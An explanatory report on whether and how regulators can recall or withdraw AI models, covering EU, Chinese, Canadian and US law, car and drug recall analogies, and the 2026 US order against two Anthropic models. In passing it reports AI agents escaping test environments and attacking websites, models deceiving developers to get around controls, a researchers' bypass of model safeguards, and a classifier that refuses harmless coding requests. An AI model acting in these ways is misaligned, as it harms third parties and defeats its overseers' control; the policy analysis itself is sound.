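# Should regulators have power to recall or withdraw AI models after deployment?

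## What is an AI recall, and why was the power proposed?

An AI recall is an order or decision that takes an AI product out of use among people who already have it. Regulators have long held comparable powers over cars and medical devices. Since 2023, some lawmakers and researchers have wanted a similar power over AI, including the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their own products, so withdrawing one can affect people who have never heard of its maker. Opponents would rather rely on lawsuits after harm has happened and on voluntary fixes by companies, and some doubt that anyone can recall such a model at all.

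### Restriction, withdrawal, recall and rollback

Suppose users discover that a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison. The chatbot is a hosted model, which means it runs on the servers of its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The provider might impose a restriction, such as blocking chemistry questions or closing the service in one country, and leave everything else running. It might choose a withdrawal, which means it stops accepting new customers but lets existing subscribers keep their access. A recall would cut off existing subscribers too. The provider might instead do a rollback, replacing the current version with last month's, and many users would notice only that the answers had changed.

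Withdrawing a hosted chatbot usually recalls it too, because the provider can do both by shutting it off on its servers. With cars, the two are separate steps. A dealer can quickly stop selling a model, but the cars already sold stay with their owners. Legal usage also varies. The EU's AI Act defines withdrawal and recall separately, whereas in American motor-vehicle law a "recall" usually means a free repair, and the car often stays on the road until its owner brings it in.

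A company can take any of these steps by choice or under a regulator's order, and users may not be able to tell which. A provider that pulls its own chatbot by choice can decide when to bring it back, but under an order it has to satisfy someone else first. The main argument for a recall power depends on this difference.

### The hearing of July 2023

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made that argument to the US Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law on 25 July 2023. Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, which Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, called unspecific and unenforceable. Russell wanted to go further. He said systems that break the rules "must be recalled from the market", for violations ranging from defaming real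 people to helping terrorists build biological weapons. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

*Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* gave a fuller list of unacceptable behaviour by AI systems: copying themselves, breaking into other computers, defaming real individuals, and perhaps divulging secrets accidentally included in their training data. Russell proposed immediate removal from the market for any of these, possibly with fines. He used "recalled", "withdrawn" and "removed" interchangeably, and seems to have wanted to end both the supply and the use of such systems.

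Russell proposed the power as a way to turn AI companies' own spending toward safety. He had seen figures of roughly $10 billion a month going into start-ups that aim at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities. That was about ten times the budget of the National Science Foundation, and no government agency could match it. Under his proposal, if a system broke one of the rules, the regulator would take it off the market until the company could demonstrate that it would never do so again. The company might go out of business while it tried. Any company that foresaw this would have a strong incentive to learn how its systems work before release, and to redesign any it couldn't understand until it could. If the threat is credible, most of the benefit comes from this work before release rather than from actual recalls.

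Read literally, the condition for return could not have been met in 2023, because nobody could show that a large language model would *never* repeat a given kind of mistake. Russell explained in his testimony that the models' internal workings were largely impossible to understand, and that training against bad answers made them rarer without eliminating them. The rule might have emptied the market, since these models were generally prone to inventing plausible falsehoods, some of them about real people. Russell told the senators that developers might say prevention is too hard because the models have no notion of truth, and he replied, "This is no excuse." He also wrote that providers must show that their systems meet the safety criteria, and "so be it" if that proves impossible.

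A softer condition, such as a failure rate below an agreed figure on an agreed test, would preserve much of the incentive and give companies a way to redeploy a recalled model, but someone would have to choose the figure.

The argument also assumes that the regulator finds out about violations. Blumenthal observed that aviation has a system for reporting accidents and incidents, while AI companies had no duty to tell anyone when something went badly wrong. The witnesses nodded when he asked whether they would favour such a duty, and Russell added that for an involuntary recall "there has to be that reporting step happening first." But a company that could lose its business by reporting a violation has a motive not to look for one, so a reporting duty would need its own penalties, or a way for outsiders to report.

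In the same opening remarks, Russell proposed a kill switch, a mechanism built into the product. His written version would require providers to include a demonstrably effective way of terminating a system and any copies it has made, and to use it on detecting conditions such as self-replication. A recall is a legal consequence that governs whether the product may be on the market at all. Without a recall, a provider could use the kill switch to stop a runaway copy and then resume selling the same model. A regulator could also recall a chatbot for defamation when nothing had run out of control. That December, Russell (2023) linked the two in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, telling a Senate forum that systems crossing certain "red lines" should be terminated immediately and removed from the market. For open-source systems he wanted termination code in every copy, which raises the separate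 problem of models that anyone can download.

Blumenthal liked the idea but had a reservation from his years as a state attorney general. He said many consumers did nothing even when there was a recall, so "there have to be teeth to it" and a "cop on the AI beat". Consumer inaction is mostly not a problem for a hosted chatbot, because the provider can cut off access without any help from the user, but somebody still has to make the provider act.

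Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, supported recall as a backup to testing. He wanted new models to pass a battery of safety tests before release. But the science of measurement was young, and he said testers would probably, at least once, wrongly judge a system safe, so "we also need a mechanism for recalling things", or for modifying them. His endorsement was limited, since Blumenthal had asked about "safety brakes", a requirement that developers be able to shut a system down, and Amodei did not say that a regulator should decide when to use the mechanism or what a company must prove to get its product back.

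Three years later those decisions were still largely unassigned. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in only seven. None gave a complete account of when operation may resume, which Russell's incentive depends on. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of them, though two language models did the coding, so the percentage should be treated with some caution. Where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harm, and mostly technical for physical harm and for AI agents that act on their own. A new legal power would therefore help most with the sort of harm a chatbot causes by what it tells people, and would do less by itself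 about agents.

### How a car recall works

Blumenthal compared the safety measures he wanted for AI with air bags and seat belts, and conceded that the analogy was imperfect. Car law is still the obvious example of a recall power. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve vehicles before companies build them, as the Congressional Research Service (2020) explained, but it may order or encourage a manufacturer to recall those that fall short on safety.

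A vehicle recall starts with a safety defect. NHTSA's *Vehicle Recalls* defines this as a problem that makes driving more dangerous and that other vehicles built to the same design or by the same process may share. NHTSA has told drivers that the duty to recall also covers faults "governed by software" if they pose an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers start many recalls themselves, and others follow an NHTSA investigation or an order that the agency obtains through the courts.

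Forcing a recall is slow because NHTSA has to complete a defect investigation before it can try. According to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023), preliminary evaluations in a sample of investigations from 2018 and 2019 stayed open for an average of 617 days, against a target of 120. Engineering analyses averaged 1,001 days, against a target of one year. A chatbot provider may release several new models in that time.

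Once a recall begins, the manufacturer sends owners a letter that has to describe the defect, the hazard, the free remedy and when it will be available, and what owners can do if they can't get the work done in a reasonable time. The remedy may be repair, replacement or repurchase. According to the agency's guidance page *What does it mean when a manufacturer initiates a safety recall*, the manufacturer initially chooses among them, though the remedy may change if it proves ineffective.

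Then comes the counting. NHTSA measures success with a completion rate:

completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable) × 100

NHTSA found that 60 percent of the vehicles that major manufacturers recalled between 2014 and 2018 had received the remedy by the fifth quarter of the recall. The rest still had the defect more than a year after the recall began, so Blumenthal had reason to be frustrated. But agency officials told GAO, the audit office of Congress, that manufacturers could repair a growing number of recalled vehicles with over-the-air updates, which don't require a visit to the dealer.

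### Waymo's recalls

The same law already applies to one kind of AI. In the spring of 2026, some of the driverless taxis run by Alphabet's subsidiary Waymo began driving into freeway construction zones. The company reported six such events in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven of its cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began sending out new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. Waymo didn't have to write to owners because it owns all the cars. This chronology comes from the company's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

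The repair did not last, although it reached the whole fleet in two weeks and so seemed to solve the 60 percent problem. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars had eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, but that three days later three cars drove into lanes marked as closed by cones. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo took its cars off freeways nationwide and on 19 November filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One recall was for cars that misread manual traffic control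 by police, and Waymo had already finished that update on 6 November. The other was for the closed lanes, for which Waymo had no remedy yet, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). As of 30 November, the cars were still staying off freeways.

This episode included most of the steps a chatbot provider might face, under different names. California's ban was a restriction imposed by a regulator, and the nationwide pause was one the company chose. Waymo called both November recalls "voluntary", and neither stopped the cars from carrying passengers on city streets.

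Waymo had a similar problem with school buses. Its cars had been stopping for buses with flashing red lights and then driving on too early. When the company filed a recall in December 2025, it stated in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that every affected vehicle already had the new software. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

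A completion rate of 100 percent shows only that the patch was delivered. When a mechanic replaces a cracked brake line, the new part is visible, so confirming that it was installed is nearly the same as confirming that the repair worked. Installing an update to a neural network doesn't give that assurance, so a regulator that wanted to recall AI models would need its own way of testing the repaired version. Remote repair is still a real advantage of software, and it applies directly to hosted chatbots, but delivering a fix is easier than confirming that it works.

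### Medicines, devices and the FDA

New drugs, by contrast, need approval before they can be sold in the United States. The maker must first show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through trials, that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. The riskiest medical devices go through a similar approval, while many others need only be substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. Once a product is on the market, manufacturers must pass on reports of serious side effects and malfunctions, doctors and patients can submit their own, and the agency can require further studies or a new warning on the label.

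When a product turns out to be dangerous, its maker usually recalls it without an order, often after pressure from a regulator. The FDA's formal powers are less complete than its reputation suggests. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order the recall of a device that has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Some diagnostic software counts as a device, so this power covers a small share of AI products. For most medicines, the agency has long lacked any general power to order a recall. It can withdraw a drug's approval, which ends lawful supply, but only after notice and the chance of a hearing. It can also ask a court for a seizure or an injunction. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately, but only if there is an imminent hazard. Much of the agency's leverage over drug companies comes from their need for its approval to sell their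 products.

Some proposals for "an FDA for AI" focus on safety checks before release rather than recall. Andrew Tutt's law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) argued that lawsuits and criminal law would be inadequate for dealing with complex algorithms. It proposed a new federal agency that could classify algorithms by their design and potential for harm, keep dangerous ones off the market until trials had proved them safe and effective, and impose disclosure rules and limits on use. The proposal did not include a recall power. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also emphasized checks before release in the title of its 2023 study of the FDA, *Safe before Sale*.

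Russell also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, citing medicines, aviation and nuclear power as precedents. His recall proposal combines the two traditions. A system could be recalled after something went wrong, as cars are, but its maker would have to prove it safe before it could return to the market, as drug makers must before selling a new drug. The design is coherent and doesn't require Congress to set up an approval scheme for every model, but it does require a regulator able to judge the proof.

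In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist known for his history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how well FDA-style approval would transfer to AI. They found the fit weak in several places because the product to be regulated is hard to define, the possible harms are highly uncertain, risks can spread from one place to another, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a model. They still expected better testing methods and experience with other AI rules to help. Their objections concern approval before sale, but the difficulty of defining the product applies at least as much to recall. If a provider changes its model every few weeks, and other firms adapt it for their own customers, a recall order has to specify which versions it covers.

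The monitoring half of the FDA model is easier to apply to AI. Reports of serious incidents are useful for chatbots as well as drugs, and Amodei told the senators that he saw no important tradeoff between requiring them and innovation.

Regulators can judge cars and medicines against established standards, but there is no agreed idea of what counts as a defect in a general-purpose AI model. Traffic law had long settled that a taxi should not drive into a construction site or pass a stopped school bus, so Waymo's critics did not have to argue the point. The FDA can weigh a blood-pressure drug's side effects against its benefit for blood pressure. A general-purpose model has no single intended use to judge it by. The same model drafts contracts, tutors children and answers chemists' questions, so recalling it over its chemistry answers would also take away the tutoring.

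Russell's list of red lines can be read as a way around this difficulty, since it forbids certain conduct whatever the model is for. This works fairly well for self-replication and for breaking into other computers, at least outside authorised security tests. Defamation and help with weapons are harder, because the regulator has to judge how often the model fails and how much its answer adds to what a library already offers. None of the witnesses in July 2023 proposed a threshold for either.

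## Which laws let a regulator take an AI model off the market?

The European Union has the clearest power to take an AI model off the market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, though it has not yet done so. Chinese regulators can suspend a generative AI service, and authorities in South Korea and Vietnam can stop some AI systems. Canada's government proposed a similar power in 2022, but the bill never passed. The United States has no recall law for AI, and the June 2026 order against two Anthropic models relied on export controls.

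### AI systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), lawmakers first wrote rules for systems, borrowing from EU product-safety law, and added the rules for models later in the negotiations. The strictest rules for systems cover "high-risk" ones, which serve as safety components in regulated products or are used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and justice.

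Suppose a hiring tool seems to reject applicants because they are disabled. Under *Article 79* of the AI Act, as published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, a national market surveillance authority would handle the case. If the authority has sufficient reason to think the tool puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must evaluate whether the tool complies with the Act. If the tool does not comply, the authority must require the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does too little, the authority itself must prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the tool on its national market.

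The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere in the EU must restrict the tool too. The period is 30 days for practices the Act bans.

Article 79's period of fifteen working days starts only once the authority has found a violation. The article sets no deadline for the evaluation that comes first, the stage at which NHTSA let car investigations stall for years.

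Authorities can also act against a system that hasn't broken the main safety rules. Perez points to Article 82, under which an authority can require changes to a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers people. Under Article 83, persistent paperwork failures, such as a missing CE mark, can lead to a recall. The Act's definition of recall includes disabling a system's use, so an authority can recall software with no physical product to return.

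However, the company that receives the order may not be the one that can carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, takes on the provider's legal duties. The original developer may still run the system on its own servers. The developer must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but Perez notes that these duties under the Act are aimed at checks before sale, not at stopping the system.

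Authorities can't use most of this yet. Article 79 has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, but the EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, an authority can't fault the hiring tool for failing to meet those duties. For now, Article 79 probably matters most for the practices that the Act has banned since February 2025.

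### General-purpose models in the EU

The Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described three escalating powers. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents, such as a summary of the training data. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including the source code. It can do this if the documents are insufficient or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger of large-scale harm from one of the most capable models.

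Under Article 93, the Commission may then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. Christoph compared this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their behaviour. A recall would therefore most likely come after failed negotiations, although the Commission could skip the optional dialogue in an emergency.

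Article 93 sets a loose legal threshold for a recall. The Commission can request risk mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Withdrawal and recall need only meet the general condition that any measure be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably want strong evidence that a recall was necessary, but the article specifies no failure rate or level of harm that a provider could use to predict one.

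A provider can refuse a request from the Commission, but the Commission can then fine it under Article 101, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph put the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The same article allows fines for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model.

Article 93 lacks the last step of Article 79, in which the authority itself takes the product off the market. This could matter for a company that depends on a single model. If a tenth of its revenue came from that model's European customers, it would lose more in a year by withdrawing the model than by paying one maximum fine. Most providers would probably still comply because they want to keep doing business in Europe, but the Commission would be relying on their compliance.

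The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, and Article 93 applies both words to models without redefining them. The natural reading is that the same meanings carry over, but it is less clear how far a recall would reach. If a thousand companies have built a model into their products, disabling it may break all of those products, and Article 93 does not specify who must warn the people using them.

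Many providers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, have also signed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its systemic risks are not acceptable. Meta has not signed. Each signatory decides for itself what is acceptable, as Perez points out, so the code does little to constrain a company that misjudges its own model.

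### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office had only 36 people in its evaluation unit just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The advocacy group Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

The Commission first used the new powers in late August, its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). MLex reported that the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia for information about safety, security and training. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office informally.

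By then the Commission had more urgent matters to look into. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Anthropic had said its model Claude reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report on another incident, in which its agents took over a German-language website, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* in the Deccan Chronicle.

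On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to an AFP report quoted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The headline, which means "EU threatens AI providers with model recall", is a little strong, because Regnier was describing what Article 93 allows and did not name a model that the Commission planned to recall. However, the Commission had not previously mentioned the power in public in connection with real incidents.

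The Commission has moved slowly since then. In October, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer incidents, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report. In November, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported an open letter asking EU leaders to follow these questions with every available step, up to removal from the market. Its supporters included Stuart Russell, who had proposed a recall power to the US Senate three years earlier.

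The Commission had not ordered any restriction, withdrawal or recall by early December. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January.

The outcome of those investigations may depend on whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and legal experts have questioned whether it covers accidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Even if the Act applies, recall would be an awkward remedy, because a company may have run a test badly while the version its customers use behaves acceptably. If the Commission finds a violation, binding promises about how the companies test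 their models seem a more natural outcome.

### China

Chinese regulators can suspend an AI service, but their rules deal mostly with illegal content. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the main rules, interim measures on generative AI, in July 2023. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem (for example, by training the model further), and report to the authorities.

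Regulators usually order suspension late in the process. They first apply existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where these laws have no relevant provision, regulators can issue a warning, publicise criticism or set a deadline for correction. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or if the circumstances are serious, they order it to suspend the service.

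These rules are a poor precedent for the recall Russell had in mind. A chatbot that produced banned political material would trigger the duty to stop and retrain, but one that gave a patient the wrong dose of a medicine would trigger it only if the answer counted as illegal content. The technical requirements that China added in 2024 also focus on unlawful content. Perez found that the only suspension in them applies to users, who lose access after entering unlawful material three times in a row or five times in a day. None of them requires a company to be able to shut down its model.

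Newer Chinese rules resemble product safety law more closely. Since 15 July 2026, providers of services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions, have had to limit functions or stop the service when they discover a major security threat, and to keep the records. Regulators can order a provider to stop the service if it breaks the rules and refuses to correct the violation, or if the circumstances are serious. App stores also have to refuse or remove apps that break the rules. Fines are higher when a violation harms someone's life or health, but they reach only 200,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large company, so an order to stop the service is the more serious sanction.

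### Canada

Canada proposed a simpler power than the EU's. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, would have let a minister order anyone responsible for a "high-impact" AI system to stop using it or making it available. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that the system's use created a serious risk of imminent harm.

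That threshold would have suited an emergency, such as a medical system that suddenly recommended dangerous doses. It would have been harder to meet for a hiring tool that discriminated against applicants over several years, because the harm might be serious but not imminent. The bill also covered systems, not general-purpose models as such, and as introduced it left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations.

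AIDA lapsed in January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended before the bill had passed. Perez lists Canada among the countries that still had no binding AI statute in July 2026. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, according to Uuk, but the board would not by itself give a Canadian minister the power that AIDA would have created.

### The United States

Congress has given regulators the power to recall particular products, such as cars and medical devices. NHTSA, the federal car safety regulator, can pursue a recall of Waymo's driving software because it is part of a car, but these laws usually don't cover general-purpose chatbots. Congress has not passed a separate recall law for AI, and a president can't create a general recall power without a basis in law.

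President Trump's main order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14,409 of June 2026, does not attempt to give regulators the power to take a model off the market. It directs officials to work with developers on a voluntary arrangement under which the government could examine some powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The relevant section expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. The order also divides AI security work among several officials without putting one in charge, so it isn't obvious who would decide that a model had to be withdrawn.

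The AI Kill Switch Act would answer that question. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with one cosponsor, Representative Moran. It would require developers above certain computing and revenue thresholds to be able to do four things:

- stop a model from producing outputs
- cut off access to it
- suspend a particular pattern of use
- shut a system down

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after an incident that meets the bill's definition. The developer would have to preserve the model's trained parameters and operating records, which would help investigators work out what went wrong. Perez calls the bill the first American proposal to give a public authority power over an AI system in operation. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

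The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it does not mention stopping a model. Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It recommends four layers of checks in each company, including an outside auditor. An auditor might find a reason to withdraw a model, but the company would still decide whether to do so.

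State laws mostly cover disclosure and reporting. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, whose current version takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. Russell said such a reporting duty had to come before any involuntary recall, but neither law lets an official interrupt the model after reading the report. Twelve states have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine and refer those who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, but no state requires operators to end the conversation.

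The closest thing to a withdrawal in state law is a licensing rule in California's AI Transparency Act. A provider that licenses its AI system to another company must revoke the licence within 96 hours if it knows that the company has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated. That company must then stop using the system, but other customers can keep it. The state's attorney general can sue to enforce these requirements.

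Even without a dedicated law, American officials can go to court under general statutes. Some have used consumer-protection law to make companies delete models built on improperly obtained data. Those cases depend on how the company behaved, so officials might not have a case if a lawfully built model turned out to be dangerous.

### How rare are these powers?

Perez's count of seven binding instruments out of forty understates how common the powers are among actual laws. Twelve of the forty are international instruments, technical standards and corporate frameworks, few of which could compel a company to do anything. The other 28 are national, regional or state instruments, but 13 of the 28 are the companion-chatbot laws, which Perez counted individually. Counting those 13 as one entry would leave seven out of sixteen. The count also omits vehicle laws and general enforcement powers.

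The seven laws are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two South Korean laws and one from Vietnam. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can request an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. No single agency is responsible for using this power, and Perez doubts that it would work in a real emergency. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

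Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires the developer and provider to fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident and to notify the authorities. The authorities can also require a suspension or recall when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail in these duties.

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding provision Perez found that applies to a general-purpose model itself. The others apply to services, systems or particular uses. Those powers may be enough when the fault lies in one product, such as a badly designed companion app. If the fault is in the model, an authority would have to find and stop each product built on it separately.

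## What happened when governments ordered AI services and models withdrawn?

Governments can get a hosted AI service switched off quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled two models worldwide less than five hours after receiving a US order, and in 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy about a day after an Italian order. Both services came back after the companies made changes. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also made companies destroy models, though only specialised ones. There is much less evidence that any of these orders prevented harm.

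### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It had the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, for defence. Mythos 5 was better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5's extra safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detected hacking-related requests and passed them to a weaker model. Anyone who got past the safeguards might therefore gain access to some of Mythos 5's abilities.

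Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way past the models' safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive then mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused (Fortune, 2026). A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no earlier sign of seeing a national security threat.

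The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees in San Francisco. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. The order was formally a restriction, since it let Americans keep their access, but Anthropic could comply only by recalling both models.

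Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's choice of customers. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, wrote that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The best argument for a letter that takes effect at once is that a process lasting months would have been useless if a hostile government had found a way to use Mythos 5's full abilities.

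The evidence that became public was weaker than that. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company later tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but officials responded to them publicly only in general terms.

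The government's actions also made the danger harder to assess. Agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and cleared it days before its release, according to sources cited in *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. The department did not impose similar controls on OpenAI's models, although they had shown comparable abilities.

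Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. It said officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". But it argued that a narrow bypass fell far short of justifying a recall, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That seems right, because nobody knows how to make a model that users can never trick. Russell's strict condition for letting Fable 5 return to the market would have kept it off indefinitely.

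### How the models came back

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by the weekend, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide. They asked for answers by 26 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

On that day, Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned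 worldwide the next day.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often.

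These terms have little to do with the reason Lutnick first gave. The June order treated access by foreigners as the danger, yet foreigners could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* noted that nobody had explained which changes satisfied the department, particularly on foreign access. Another company that received such a letter would learn from this case that it should negotiate, but it still wouldn't know what it had to prove.

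The order also affected companies it did not cover. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the supposedly voluntary process for reviewing new models (S&P Global, 2026).

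### Was the order lawful?

Lutnick had no recall statute to use, so he relied on two provisions of export-control law. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explained that the department often sends letters of this general type to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Lutnick's letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

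The main legal doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export. A user in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer, but the model stays on its servers. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

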